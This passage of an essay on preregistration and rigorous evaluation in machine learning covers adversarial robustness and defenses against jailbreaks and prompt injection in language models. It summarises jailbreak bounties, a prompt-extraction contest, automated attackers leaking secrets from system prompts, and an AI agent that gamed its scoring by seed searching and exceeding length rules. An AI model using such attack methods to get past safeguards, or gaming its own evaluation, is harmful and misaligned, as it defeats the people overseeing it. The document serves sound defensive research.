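Machine learning researchers have tried something close to registered reports. In 2020 the organizers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran a pilot study called *The pre-registration experiment*. They hoped to weaken the incentive to beat the best published score. That incentive leads researchers to leave failed ideas out of their papers, so other groups waste time on the same ideas. Authors submitted a paper with an experimental plan but no results, so reviewers had to judge the reasoning and the design. The authors ran the experiments after acceptance.

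PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 finished papers, including one on adversarial robustness. The organizers ran the workshop again in 2021 and accepted ten proposals. According to the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, authors had about six months after the decisions to submit their results. A second review then checked that they had made a good-faith attempt to carry out their plans.

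The preregistration workshops showed that reviewers can assess machine learning papers without results and that many authors will then finish the work. But the authors were volunteers and there was no comparison group, so the workshops can't show whether preregistration made the findings more reliable.

### Predictive models

Machine learning researchers already have a safeguard that psychologists lack. They train models on one set of examples, choose among them with another, and are supposed to use a third, the test set, only once. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this still leaves researchers a lot of freedom, because they can redefine the problem. In their example, a model predicts how widely a social media post will spread. If the task is to say whether a post will get at least ten reposts, accuracy can come close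 to 100%, because few posts get that many. If the task is to predict the number of reposts, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result and present it as a success.

Hofman and colleagues propose registering a study in two steps. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome, the input variables, how they will split and transform the data, the measure of success and the rival methods. Before opening the test set, they record the final model and its settings, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes since the first step. They can still experiment during training, but readers can see which decisions they made after the first step.

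Hofman and colleagues gave the form to six doctoral students in 90-minute sessions to see how people would use it. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables. Several needed reminders to settle on one approach before training. One student planned to fill in missing answers with the average and kept to that plan even after deciding that the most common answer would be better. The students had just had preregistration explained to them, but when asked what they would do if the test score was lower than expected, three of the six described going back to the test data in ways that could make the final score misleading unless they reported doing so. A study of six supervised students with no comparison group can't show how much the form would improve published research.

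### The debate in language research

Van Miltenburg and colleagues made a similar proposal for natural language processing (NLP). They had searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied with *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, a dialogue between a supporter and a skeptic.

The skeptic points out that most NLP papers use existing datasets, so researchers can look at the data first and then preregister whatever they find. The supporter answers that collecting new data would solve this and stop the field from tailoring its methods to the same few benchmarks. The skeptic also thinks negative results are harder to establish. One good result shows that a technique can help with a task, but showing that it never helps would require testing every version of it on every dataset.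 The difficulty is reversed for a defense against attacks, since one working attack refutes a claim of robustness on that input.

The skeptic also argues that researchers who state a hypothesis publicly could become more attached to it and defend it harder when the first results are disappointing. Søgaard and colleagues offer no data on this, and a plan that also fixes the analysis would leave such researchers less room to rescue the hypothesis.

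They recommend reviewed preregistration only for confirmatory work in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medical or legal decisions. They argue that errors elsewhere in NLP do little harm because others can quickly correct them by repeating the experiments.

### Experiments that cost a dollar

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, draws the opposite conclusion from the low cost of experiments. She discusses studies that use language models as participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas. Psychology researchers have many choices, but each new version of an experiment takes money and time. Machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but a fixed test set limits the choices. Experiments on AI agents are cheap to rerun and leave many choices open, so a researcher can try many versions and report the one that worked.

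Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration has any benefit when an experiment takes "$1 and 30 seconds." At that rate, a researcher could run 60 versions in half an hour for $60. If no effect existed and the versions were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 95%.

To show how much researchers' choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment. On her index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from clearly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the number,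 to above 1.0. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and reported consistent, humanlike anchoring, or picked other versions and reported none.

The exercise shows that a general claim about "language models" can rest on a small and favorable part of the evidence. The range does not prove that the effect is an illusion, and Vaccaro takes no position on whether models really show anchoring. The nine models may behave differently, and some questions may produce more anchoring than others. Only the outlier rule is purely a choice about analysis.

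Under Vaccaro's template, researchers register the exact model version, its settings and the full text of every prompt. If another model will score the replies, they also register its version and instructions. They decide in advance how to handle refusals, and they report their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. Testing fifteen prompts before choosing one is acceptable, but readers should know about it, because the researcher may have chosen the prompt that produced the expected result. Researchers who plan to test robustness across several models must name them all beforehand and report every one.

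The template also allows studies to develop in stages, as long as researchers write the rules for each change beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, the researchers will lengthen the context by 500 tokens (short pieces of text), and if it is above 90%, they will switch to harder questions from a reserve set.

In response to objections, Vaccaro argues that researchers who preregister can still report surprising discoveries, as long as they label them exploratory. She adds that preregistration doesn't require significance tests, since a plan can specify an estimate or a measure of predictive accuracy. If any single version of an experiment seems arbitrary, researchers can register a range of versions and a rule for combining the results.

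She also considers the view, close to that of Søgaard and colleagues, that sharing code is enough because anyone can rerun the experiment. She answers that shared code reproduces the published version but not the ones the researcher abandoned, which reviewers have neither the time nor the money to search for. Yet reruns of her own experiment take little compute, so an outsider could run all 2,430 versions and expose a selective claim without knowing anything about the original researcher's search.

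Her case is weaker where she relies on preregistration's record in psychology. She cites van den Akker and colleagues, among others, as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but their study found no significant difference in either.

The hardest objection is that researchers can explore first and register afterwards. Vaccaro's template includes a statement that data collection has not begun, and she argues that a public record makes lying riskier, especially if researchers also share their raw outputs. She accepts that dishonest researchers can lie anyway. When experiments are quick to run, this evasion is as easy as a hidden search. Someone could run the entire experiment in an afternoon, register the winning version that evening and rerun it the next day to produce outputs with the right dates.

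## What would a preregistered defense evaluation fix, and what must it leave open?

Preregistration works because researchers commit to the test before they know the results. But testing a defense requires an adaptive attack, which nobody can design without studying the defense and seeing how earlier attempts fail. An author who preregisters an attack too early will probably commit to a weak one.

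### Fixing an attack and adapting it

For each of the thirteen defenses they evaluated, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, listed reasons the defense might fail, then built an attack and tried it. When it fell short, they used what they had learned to build the next one. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so preregistering a single attack would have missed weaknesses in some of them.

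A defense can look stronger than it is when the attack isn't adapted to it. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) predicted in advance that an attack would beat its defense at most 20% of the time. The attack succeeded in 4 of 50 cases (8%), which confirmed the prediction, but a search added later succeeded in 34 of 50 (68%).

*RAISED* (2026), which trains AI agents to resist prompt injection, ran another team's adaptive attack without changing its code or protocol. The attack improves by learning from its successes, but it had none against most combinations of model and defense. The paper states that a failed run is not evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks, and it limits its claim to injections that an attacker writes without reference to the model. A more informative test would have required changing the attack's protocol, which a strict preregistration would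 discourage.

### A simulated cerebellum

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum*, Liu, Li and Chen (2020) asked whether the wiring of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that learns to control movement, protects it from adversarial examples. The paper is one of two on robustness in PMLR's volume from the 2020 preregistration workshop. They thought the question suited preregistration because either answer would be useful. A robust model could inspire new defenses, and a vulnerable one would suggest that neuroscientists could fool a real cerebellum. So they had less reason to want a high score than most people who test a defense.

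Their model has two layers. The first passes the input to as many as 200,000 simulated cells through random connections that never change, and the second learns to turn the cells' activity into an answer. They tested three features of the real cerebellum:

- its great width;
- its sparse wiring, in which each cell receives only about four inputs;
- long-term depression, a lasting weakening of connections after repeated stimulation, which they imitated by subtracting each cell's recent average activity.

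For CIFAR-10, they put this model on top of the image-processing layers of an ordinary network, VGG-11.

The plan fixed the epsilons at 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and at 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It named two attacks, FGSM and PGD, and proposed 40 PGD steps with a step size of 0.01. Liu and colleagues could tune these PGD settings to avoid being misled by gradient masking. They also promised to check for masking by plotting the gradients, doubling the number of steps, removing the limit on epsilon, and comparing PGD with FGSM, which PGD should always beat.

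| Network, on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (the baseline) | 93.0% | 43.1% | 15.4% |
| ResNet-50, another ordinary network | 94.6% | 20.4% | 0.0% |
| VGG-11 with a plain two-layer model | 92.9% | 44.8% | 33.8% |
| The same with long-term depression | 92.8% | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| The same with sparse wiring | 92.8% | 48.2% | 39.3% |
| VGG-11 with the full cerebellum model | 92.7% | 46.0% | 36.1% |

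Liu and colleagues wrote that they skipped the masking checks because they had found no considerable improvement in robustness. Yet accuracy under PGD at 8/255 had more than doubled, from 15.4% for the baseline to 36.1% for the cerebellum model.

Their conclusion about long-term depression and sparse wiring is still reasonable, because the plain two-layer model already reached 33.8% without either. But they did not explain why the plain model beat the baseline by 18 points. They used no adversarial training, and ResNet-50 fell to 0.0% under the same attack, so masking is a plausible explanation. The checks they skipped might have detected it.

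There was some logic in skipping the checks, since masking can't make a robust model look vulnerable. But a comparison between models needs them even when the result is negative, because masking can inflate one model's score more than another's and hide a real difference. The plan also didn't say how large an improvement would count as "considerable", so Liu and colleagues decided this after seeing the results.

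Because the plan is public, readers can spot other discrepancies. The final list of settings gives a PGD step size of 0.1 instead of the planned 0.01, and the paper's list of modifications does not mention the change. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, and pixel values run from 0 to 1, each step on CIFAR-10 was more than three times the epsilon of 8/255, so PGD could test only the edges of the allowed range. The paper also reports no results for the planned test of whether adversarial examples made for one trained copy of the model would fool another.

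One experiment went beyond the plan. Liu and colleagues trained and attacked the cerebellum model on one MNIST image at a time instead of 50, and accuracy under PGD at an epsilon of 0.1 rose from 55.8% to 95.2%. They suspected that they had set the attack's parameters badly for this batch size, but the experiments ran 50 times slower, which made tuning impractical. The FGSM result supports their suspicion. FGSM lowered accuracy to 89.0%, and under the plan, a PGD attack weaker than FGSM was a sign that something was wrong with PGD. They put the result in an appendix and said that it was outside the protocol. Without a registered plan, an author could have presented the 95.2% as the main finding.

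### A defense for building regulations

Yingyan He preregistered a test of a defense in a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), whereas Liu and colleagues were not proposing a defense. The defense protects a system that answers questions about UK building regulations by looking up passages in a collection of documents. The attacker adds documents with false information, such as the wrong width for an escape stair. The defense has three layers. The first favors passages from an approved list of documents so strongly that others drop out. The second compares claims with a table of official values. The third withholds any answer that a checking model cannot confirm from the cited text.

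The registration dates from 4 October 2026, before the first attack run, and 16 dated amendments follow the original text. To pass, the full defense had to cut the attack success rate to at most 10% and to at most half the undefended rate. The undefended rate was 15.7%, so the limit was 7.9%. With the full defense, attacks succeeded 0% of the time.

The full defense passed its main test largely by refusing to answer, but it was nearly useless. Under attack, it refused about 80% of the questions and answered only 16.7% correctly, compared with 42.1% for the undefended system. The first layer alone did much better, with an attack success rate of 2.3%, no refusals and 85.7% correct answers. The plan limited the loss of accuracy on a clean document collection to 5 percentage points, but the registered test of that limit used only the first layer. Every configuration with the third layer lost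 between 58 and 74 points on questions without an attack.

The defense was also never tested against the more successful of the two main attacks. With no defense, planting false passages worked on 33 of 150 questions, while an attack on the system's graph of linked facts worked on 22. The plan called for testing the defense against both, but the thesis discloses that the false-passage test was never run.

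The adaptive attacks had a similar gap. Before running them, He declared which files the attacker could read and set a limit on queries, then built one attack for each layer. None did better than the ordinary attack. He says this does not demonstrate robustness, because each attack made only one pass. One was supposed to revise its text using the checking model's verdicts, but that feedback loop was never connected. He identified only after the main experiments a route by which false content could reach the model uninspected by any of the three layers. An adaptive attacker would try that route next, but the registered attacks were already fixed.

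### What to fix and what to leave open

These studies suggest fixing the claim and the scoring while allowing changes that make the attack stronger. Extra attacks can't raise a correctly scored result, so this freedom doesn't help an author who wants a high score. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted a similar arrangement for their public leaderboard in *RobustBench*. They run AutoAttack on the models and also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders.

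A plan still needs a minimum set of attacks, or an author could register one weak attack and add no others. Computing power alone is a poor minimum. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a guard model, which screens a language model's prompts and replies. The guard reduced their main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time with one-thirtieth of the search budget. The minimum should therefore include different kinds of attack. It should also name the attack software, since Cinà and colleagues warn that unverified attack code can bias an evaluation.

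Authors should also log every attack they run and include the code, so that other researchers can check how good the attacks were. An adaptive attack on JBShield, a jailbreak defense, had a reported success rate of 0%. When other researchers re-tested the defense for *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), they found no detailed description of the attack's loss function and no public code, so they could not tell how good the original attack had been.

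Finally, the plan should define what would count as failure. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers worded their conclusions for each outcome, including failure, before they collected the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also explains in advance what it would mean if a defense held or failed. But it describes success only as a "near-zero" rate, and a plan should specify the number.

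The sample plan below is a proposal for an image defense tested on CIFAR-10, and its numbers are only illustrative.

1. The team claims at least 50% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, against a white-box attacker, and at least 85% accuracy on unaltered images.
2. The claim covers one saved copy of the network, which the team identifies by a code computed from the file. If the team changes the network, it files a new plan and keeps the old one public.
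3. The team tests 1,000 images, drawn with a random seed stated here. An image counts as correct only if the network labels the original correctly and no attack breaks it. All 1,000 images stay in the denominator.
4. At a minimum, the team runs AutoAttack with its standard settings and PGD with 100 steps, ten restarts and two different losses. It also writes down five reasons why this defense might fail and builds an attack to test each one. The plan names the software for the standard attacks.
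5. The team may add or strengthen attacks until it submits the paper. It may not remove an attack's results unless the attack broke the rules of the threat model, in which case the log shows how.
6. The team doubles the number of steps in each iterative attack until two doublings in a row break no more images. If it runs out of computing time first, the result is inconclusive.
7. Whatever the score, the team removes the limit on epsilon, compares PGD with a one-step attack, and tests whether its attacks can find a planted weakness. If an attack fails one of these checks and the team can't repair it, the result is inconclusive.
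8. The team logs every attack on every version of the defense, including abandoned versions, with the date, code, settings and score.
9. The claim fails if either accuracy is below its limit. A robust accuracy between 50% and 54% is too close to call with 1,000 images. Above that, if the attacks have passed the checks, the paper may say that the claim survived the attacks in the log.

Suppose 610 of 1,000 images survive PGD after 100 steps, 560 after 200, 541 after 400, and still 541 after 800 and 1,600. The team stops doubling the steps and records a score of 54.1%. A colleague then notices a weak component and builds an attack that breaks 90 of the remaining images, which lowers the score to 45.1%, and the claim fails. Under an ordinary preregistration, the team could report the colleague's attack as an exploratory extra and keep 54.1% as the main result. Under this one, the main result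 becomes 45.1%, just as 34 successes in 50 would have replaced 4 in 50 in the study of safety guards.

The fifth item reverses the common rule against repeating a valid run in search of a better result. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a preregistered experiment on software testing, followed that rule. Under the sample plan, rerunning an attack does no harm, because every image it breaks counts. The study also kept a record of deviations that the researchers could add to but not edit, and the same format would suit an attack log well. When one run kept failing, the researchers recorded, before a fifth and final attempt, that another failure would count as missing data.

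A plan for testing a language model's defense would also have to fix the model version, the judge and the number of tries per request. People would need to check the attacks the judge counts as successful, because judges make mistakes. The plan should set a limit on how many harmless requests the defense may refuse, so that a defense cannot pass by refusing nearly everything.

### Exploring first and registering later

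The most obvious way around such a plan is to run the experiments privately and register afterwards. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose their pilot work for this reason, and the log serves the same purpose here. Private work on attacks is harmless, even helpful, if the author then registers the strongest one. Private work does harm if the author uses it to keep whichever version of the defense happens to survive the minimum attacks, or to list five possible reasons for failure that the author already knows won't produce a successful attack. The plan's date wouldn't reveal either practice, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the log was complete.

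Readers must also trust researchers who register an analysis of existing data. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) registered a new analysis of another team's public results on adversarial training. The researchers said they had not examined any outcomes before registering, but a registry can't verify that.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a partial solution. Researchers register a study for a language model that has not been released yet, so they can't try the study on that model first. In the paper's tests, this eliminated a large share of the p-hacked results unless the threshold for calling a result p-hacked was very low. Researchers who propose a defense could likewise promise to apply it, unchanged, to the next release of an open-weight model. That would expose a defense tuned to the quirks of one model, but it could miss a defense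 that masks gradients, which might well mask them on the next model too.

Researchers who register honestly still make choices after seeing data. *TARE* (2026), a preregistered study of backdoor defenses, lists six such choices. Registration didn't prevent them, but readers can take them into account.

### Registering effort

A plan can specify hours of work or computing time, but not ingenuity. Someone could spend 40 hours on attacks that were never likely to work, and the record would look the same as if a sincere attempt had failed. The sample plan therefore requires evidence that effort should produce, such as five specific reasons the defense might fail, an attack for each, and proof that the attacks can find a planted weakness. This makes a halfhearted evaluation easier to spot, but the team may still not think of the right attack, so a successful team may say only that its claim survived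 the attacks in the log.

Even a sincere team might benefit from waiting to register the five reasons, since it will understand the defense better after attacking it for a while. Vaccaro's staged designs allow this. The team could register the claim and the scoring first, study the defense for a fixed period, and then add the reasons in a dated amendment before running the final attacks.

### Deadlines

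Machine learning researchers publish quickly, and reviewing a plan before the experiments begin could take longer than the experiments. Registering a plan without review takes little time. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) registered each pilot beforehand with a short text file in a public repository, which recorded the date. The researchers had also written a script to enforce the procedure, but later found no evidence that it had ever run, so a quick system still needs someone to check it.

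Preregistration is harder for companies that constantly update their products. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) argues that it suits a single analysis, such as one of DNA evidence in a criminal case, better than a deployed model whose goals may change. The paper suggests that companies keep dated copies of their models so that people can examine the version that made a disputed decision. A defense evaluation could also test a saved copy, but the result would apply only to that copy, and a later update could introduce a weakness.

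A tight schedule does the most damage when it leaves no time to revise the attacks, as happened in the building regulations thesis. Only five weeks passed between the registration on 4 October and the last experiments on 8 November. That was enough to write and amend the plan, but the thesis cites limited time as a constraint on repeated runs and on further rounds of the adaptive attacks.

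## Should someone else choose the attack?

Preregistration makes authors choose their attacks earlier, but they still choose them. The alternative is to let someone who did not build the defense choose. Arrangements for this differ in when that person chooses and in what the person gains if the defense breaks.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the attack | When | What the chooser gains from a break |
|---|---|---|---|
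| Author's own test | The author | At any time | Nothing, and it may sink the paper |
| Reviewer's request | A reviewer | After the defense is finished, before acceptance | Very little |
| Required minimum | A conference or leaderboard | Often before the defense exists | Nothing |
| Contest or bounty | Anyone who enters | After the defender freezes the defense | Prize money |
| Independent evaluation | An outside team | Usually after publication | A paper or a fee |

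No conference seems to have made testing against attacks chosen by reviewers a formal condition of acceptance, though reviewers can always ask for another experiment. Such a rule would help because authors could not build a defense around attacks that nobody had named yet. But the authors would still run the attacks themselves, and running PGD for 1,000 steps is little use if their code computes the wrong gradient. Carlini thinks that too few reviewers can judge an evaluation, and designing an attack is harder.

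### Required attacks

A required minimum, such as AutoAttack on the RobustBench leaderboard, takes less work, but someone has to decide which attacks to include and whose code to use. AttackBench narrows that choice. Cinà and colleagues used it to test 102 attacks on nine networks, giving every attack the same query budget. For each network, AttackBench builds a best known curve from the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each perturbation size. An attack's optimality is 1 if its own curve matches the best known curve everywhere, and it falls as the area between the two curves grows.

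Two implementations of the same attack can score very differently. APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the loss. A rule that required "APGD" without naming the implementation would let an author use the 26% version.

A required set also goes out of date. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

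Defenders can also fit a defense to a fixed set of attacks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately useless defense, written in a few lines of code, that added random noise to the image and rounded the model's class scores to 0 or 1. Two attacks failed completely, one because the noise kept moving the boundary it tried to follow, and the other because the rounding hid the small changes in score it needed. An author who tries many versions of a defense against the required attacks could produce a similar defense by accident.

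### Contests

In a contest, the attackers want the defense to fail, but they may know very little about it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a 2017 contest at NIPS (now NeurIPS) with 107 defenses and 156 attacks. The best defenses classified more than 90% of all the adversarial images correctly, but no defense kept more than 53.6% accuracy against its most damaging attack. The contest ranked defenses by their average accuracy, although a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best.

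According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the attack programs could not interact with the defenses they faced. The guided denoiser discussed earlier won, but its accuracy later fell to 0% under a white-box attack.

A contest the next year let attackers query each defense 1,000 times per image. *Guessing Smart* (2018) reported how its new attack did in that contest because researchers' own tests are often "cherry-picked."

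Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that would give attackers full access to the defense, including its code and weights. The defense has to label pictures as a bird or a bicycle. It may abstain when unsure, but it must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. Attackers may submit any picture, as long as several human judges agree on what it shows, and one confident mistake breaks the defense. Half the prize money goes to the first defense that survives for 90 days, and the rest goes to attackers. Teams can also offer their own money as a reward for breaking their defense. They get it back if nobody succeeds, so an overconfident team would lose money.

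The main contest of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* seems never to have started. The organizers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, and in December 2019 one entry scored 100% against all of them. The challenge's public page still lists the main contest as a future phase.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that ran to completion, with 163 registered teams. Defenders hid a secret in a language model's instructions and tried to stop the model from revealing it. They submitted 72 defenses, and the organizers accepted 44 after checking that the model still handled ordinary requests. Other teams then attacked these finished defenses, and all 44 leaked the secret at least once.

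Attackers extracted a secret in only 4% of the 137,063 chats. But in 610 of the 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defense (51%), the team succeeded at least once. The attackers' screen didn't show how each defense worked, but many guessed, because they assumed that other teams had built defenses like their own. Organizers can also tell attackers how the defenses work, as *LLMail-Inject* (2025) did with its 839 participants. Its organizers strengthened the defenses between its two phases, so the results of each phase apply to a different system.

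Prizes influence where attackers spend their time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with $171,800 in prizes, some of them awarded for speed and for the total number of successful attacks. Someone paid this way has a reason to leave the hardest target until last. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019), a secure programming contest, counters this by randomizing the order in which teams see the entries and capping how many flaws a team can report in each one. The organizers of the 2025 contest also warn that the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o3 model may have been inflated because the model joined late.

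### A bounty that nobody won

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a defense from the AI company Anthropic that screens both the questions a model receives and its answers. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The top reward was $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

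The company then put an improved version online for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons, and left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of both tests, reports that 339 participants got past at least one question and spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak, and the company paid the four a total of $55,000. A five-day demonstration would have looked like a second success for the defense.

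The second test helps in judging how much the unclaimed bounty proves, although it doesn't show that the first system was breakable, because the two tests used different classifiers and questions. If universal jailbreaks against the first system were as easy to find as in the demonstration, at an average of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be e^(−4720/3700), or 28%. The rate comes from a single success, so this estimate is rough. Still, an unclaimed bounty, like any failed attack, is weak evidence of robustness unless someone can estimate how often the same people would break a vulnerable system.

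Outsiders chose the attacks, but the company chose the questions and defined success. Willison (2025), a software developer, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak (one that worked on all the questions) counted, because a method that worked on some of them would still reveal a worrying gap. Participants still got some harmful information. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's, the best attempt got answers to six of the ten questions.

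Sharma and colleagues traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and they did not count it against the classifier. Excluding it is fair if the claim is only about the classifier, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

A later bounty, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, offers up to $35,000 and lets the company judge submissions by its "sole criteria and discretion." An independent judge, or a public grading rule fixed in advance, would remove the company's remaining freedom.

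Even the measured effort depends on a counting rule. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests a successor, counts queries only from people whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This leaves out people who joined for other reasons. Participants self-reported how long each jailbreak took to develop.

### An automated attacker

An automated attacker can keep testing a defense after people lose interest. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks by an automated adaptive attacker, in rounds of ten, on nine configurations of a chatbot with three secrets in its instructions. The table shows when each configuration first had a critical leak, which in practice meant all three secrets.

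| Configuration | First critical leak |
|---|---|
| No defense | Almost immediately |
| Screening of the user's messages | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | Round 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | Round 84 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | Round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the instructions | Round 277 |
| All defenses except the output filter | None in 500 rounds, but 23 minor leaks |
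| Output filter alone | None in 500 rounds |
| All defenses together | None in 500 rounds |

After 25 rounds, only the undefended chatbot had leaked everything. The later failures came suddenly, after long periods with almost no leaks, so an evaluator could not have predicted them from the trend. Even the sample plan's stopping rule, which ends testing after two fruitless doublings of the number of rounds, could have missed them. A team that started at 25 rounds and counted only critical leaks would have stopped at 100 and passed the two defenses that broke at rounds 247 and 277.

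The output filter's perfect record is weaker evidence of security than it seems. The filter blocked any reply that contained text from the chatbot's instructions, and the scoring checked for the same kind of text. A reply that disguised a secret could therefore have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. In the 2024 contest, attackers beat filters by getting models to give the secret in an altered form.

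Deep and colleagues also conclude that every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but the combination without the output filter leaked only fragments. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company whose tools the paper recommends for checking defenses, so an outside evaluator can have a stake in the result too.

### AI agents that write attacks

Outside testing has been rare partly because it takes so much skilled work. *AutoAdvExBench* gave AI agents published image defenses to break, to measure how much of that work they could do. In the final 2025 version, the best combination of agents broke 87% of defenses that experts had rewritten as exercises, but only 37% of those in their original research code. Current models are much stronger than the ones tested, so the 37% figure is probably out of date.

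The researchers could run the defenses from only 46 of the 211 papers with suitable public code. Most of the others failed after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. The researchers also warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, so a successful attack in the benchmark does not always refute the original paper. Authors could avoid much of this trouble by releasing a packaged copy of their code that runs on any machine, which Brown and colleagues required in their contest rules.

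By 2026, agents were improving the attack algorithms themselves. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents more than 30 published attacks on language models and a script that scored new ones. The agents repeatedly wrote a new attack, tested it and revised it. On 40 requests that the agents had not seen, their best attack succeeded against an OpenAI safety filter 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published attack. Against MetaSecAlign, a defense that Nasr and colleagues had already broken, the agents' best attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best published attack, although the agents had developed theirs on other models.

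A run against the safety filter tried 100 versions of the attack, each with a budget of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible speed for one modern AI chip, that adds up to about 17 minutes, not counting the agent and the final tests. The paper argues that any new defense should have to survive this kind of testing. It takes so little computation that a conference could reasonably run it on every defense paper with working code, though people would still have to check the results.

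Agents exploit researcher degrees of freedom too. When one ran out of real improvements, it began searching through random seeds and made its attack text longer than the rules allowed. Its score improved on the request it was practicing on but not on unseen ones. The agents mostly recombined published ideas and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks, so they may miss the weakness in a defense that works in a new way.

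Authors can run the same agents while they develop a defense, and this should catch many mistakes before publication. But an author who keeps revising a defense until the agent fails to break it has again selected it for withstanding a known attack. An outside tester should therefore use a different agent, or at least attacks the author has not seen, and start only after the author has frozen the defense.

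## Can authors report every attack setting instead of choosing one?

An author can run every reasonable attack setting and publish all the results, instead of picking one setting or letting someone else pick it. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. Researchers who study attacks on classifiers have their own version, the security curve, which shows how accuracy falls as an attack gets stronger.

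### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Before psychologists analyze their data, they have to exclude some participants, combine answers and sort people into groups, and they often have several sensible ways to do each. Steegen and colleagues run the same statistical test on every dataset these options can produce.

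They demonstrated this on a published paper by Durante and colleagues about whether women's religiosity and politics change with their fertility over the menstrual cycle, and whether the change differs between single women and women in relationships. In its first study, of 275 women, the published analysis found such a difference for religiosity (p = 0.012). That analysis depended on five choices:

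- which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility (five options);
- how to estimate when the next cycle starts (two);
- who counts as single (three);
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and how to identify them (three);
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two).

Steegen and colleagues took the alternatives from other papers by the same researchers where possible. The options make 180 combinations, 60 of which are inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result. If no real difference existed, about 6 would be significant on average.

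The second study, of 502 women, was more ambiguous, with significant results for religiosity in 88 of 210 combinations. Much depended on how researchers classified women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner." Durante and colleagues counted them as single. When Steegen and colleagues counted them as in a relationship, most of the results were no longer significant. Future researchers could avoid the problem by wording that answer more precisely, which would cut the 210 combinations to 70. Preregistration would not have exposed this dependence, because a registered plan still produces one result from one arbitrary combination.

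The psychologists Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, developed a similar method in *Specification Curve* (2015). They call one complete set of choices a specification, and they list every specification that is justified in theory, statistically valid and not redundant. They plot the estimates from smallest to largest, mark the choices behind each one underneath, and then test all the specifications jointly. A count such as 88 of 210 is hard to interpret without a joint test because the specifications use data from the same people, so their results tend to rise and fall together. One way to run the test is to repeatedly shuffle people between the groups at random, rerun every specification, and see how often the shuffled data produce at least as many significant results.

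The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), applies the method to three findings from two papers, one about discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and the other about hurricanes with female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

### Multiverses in machine learning

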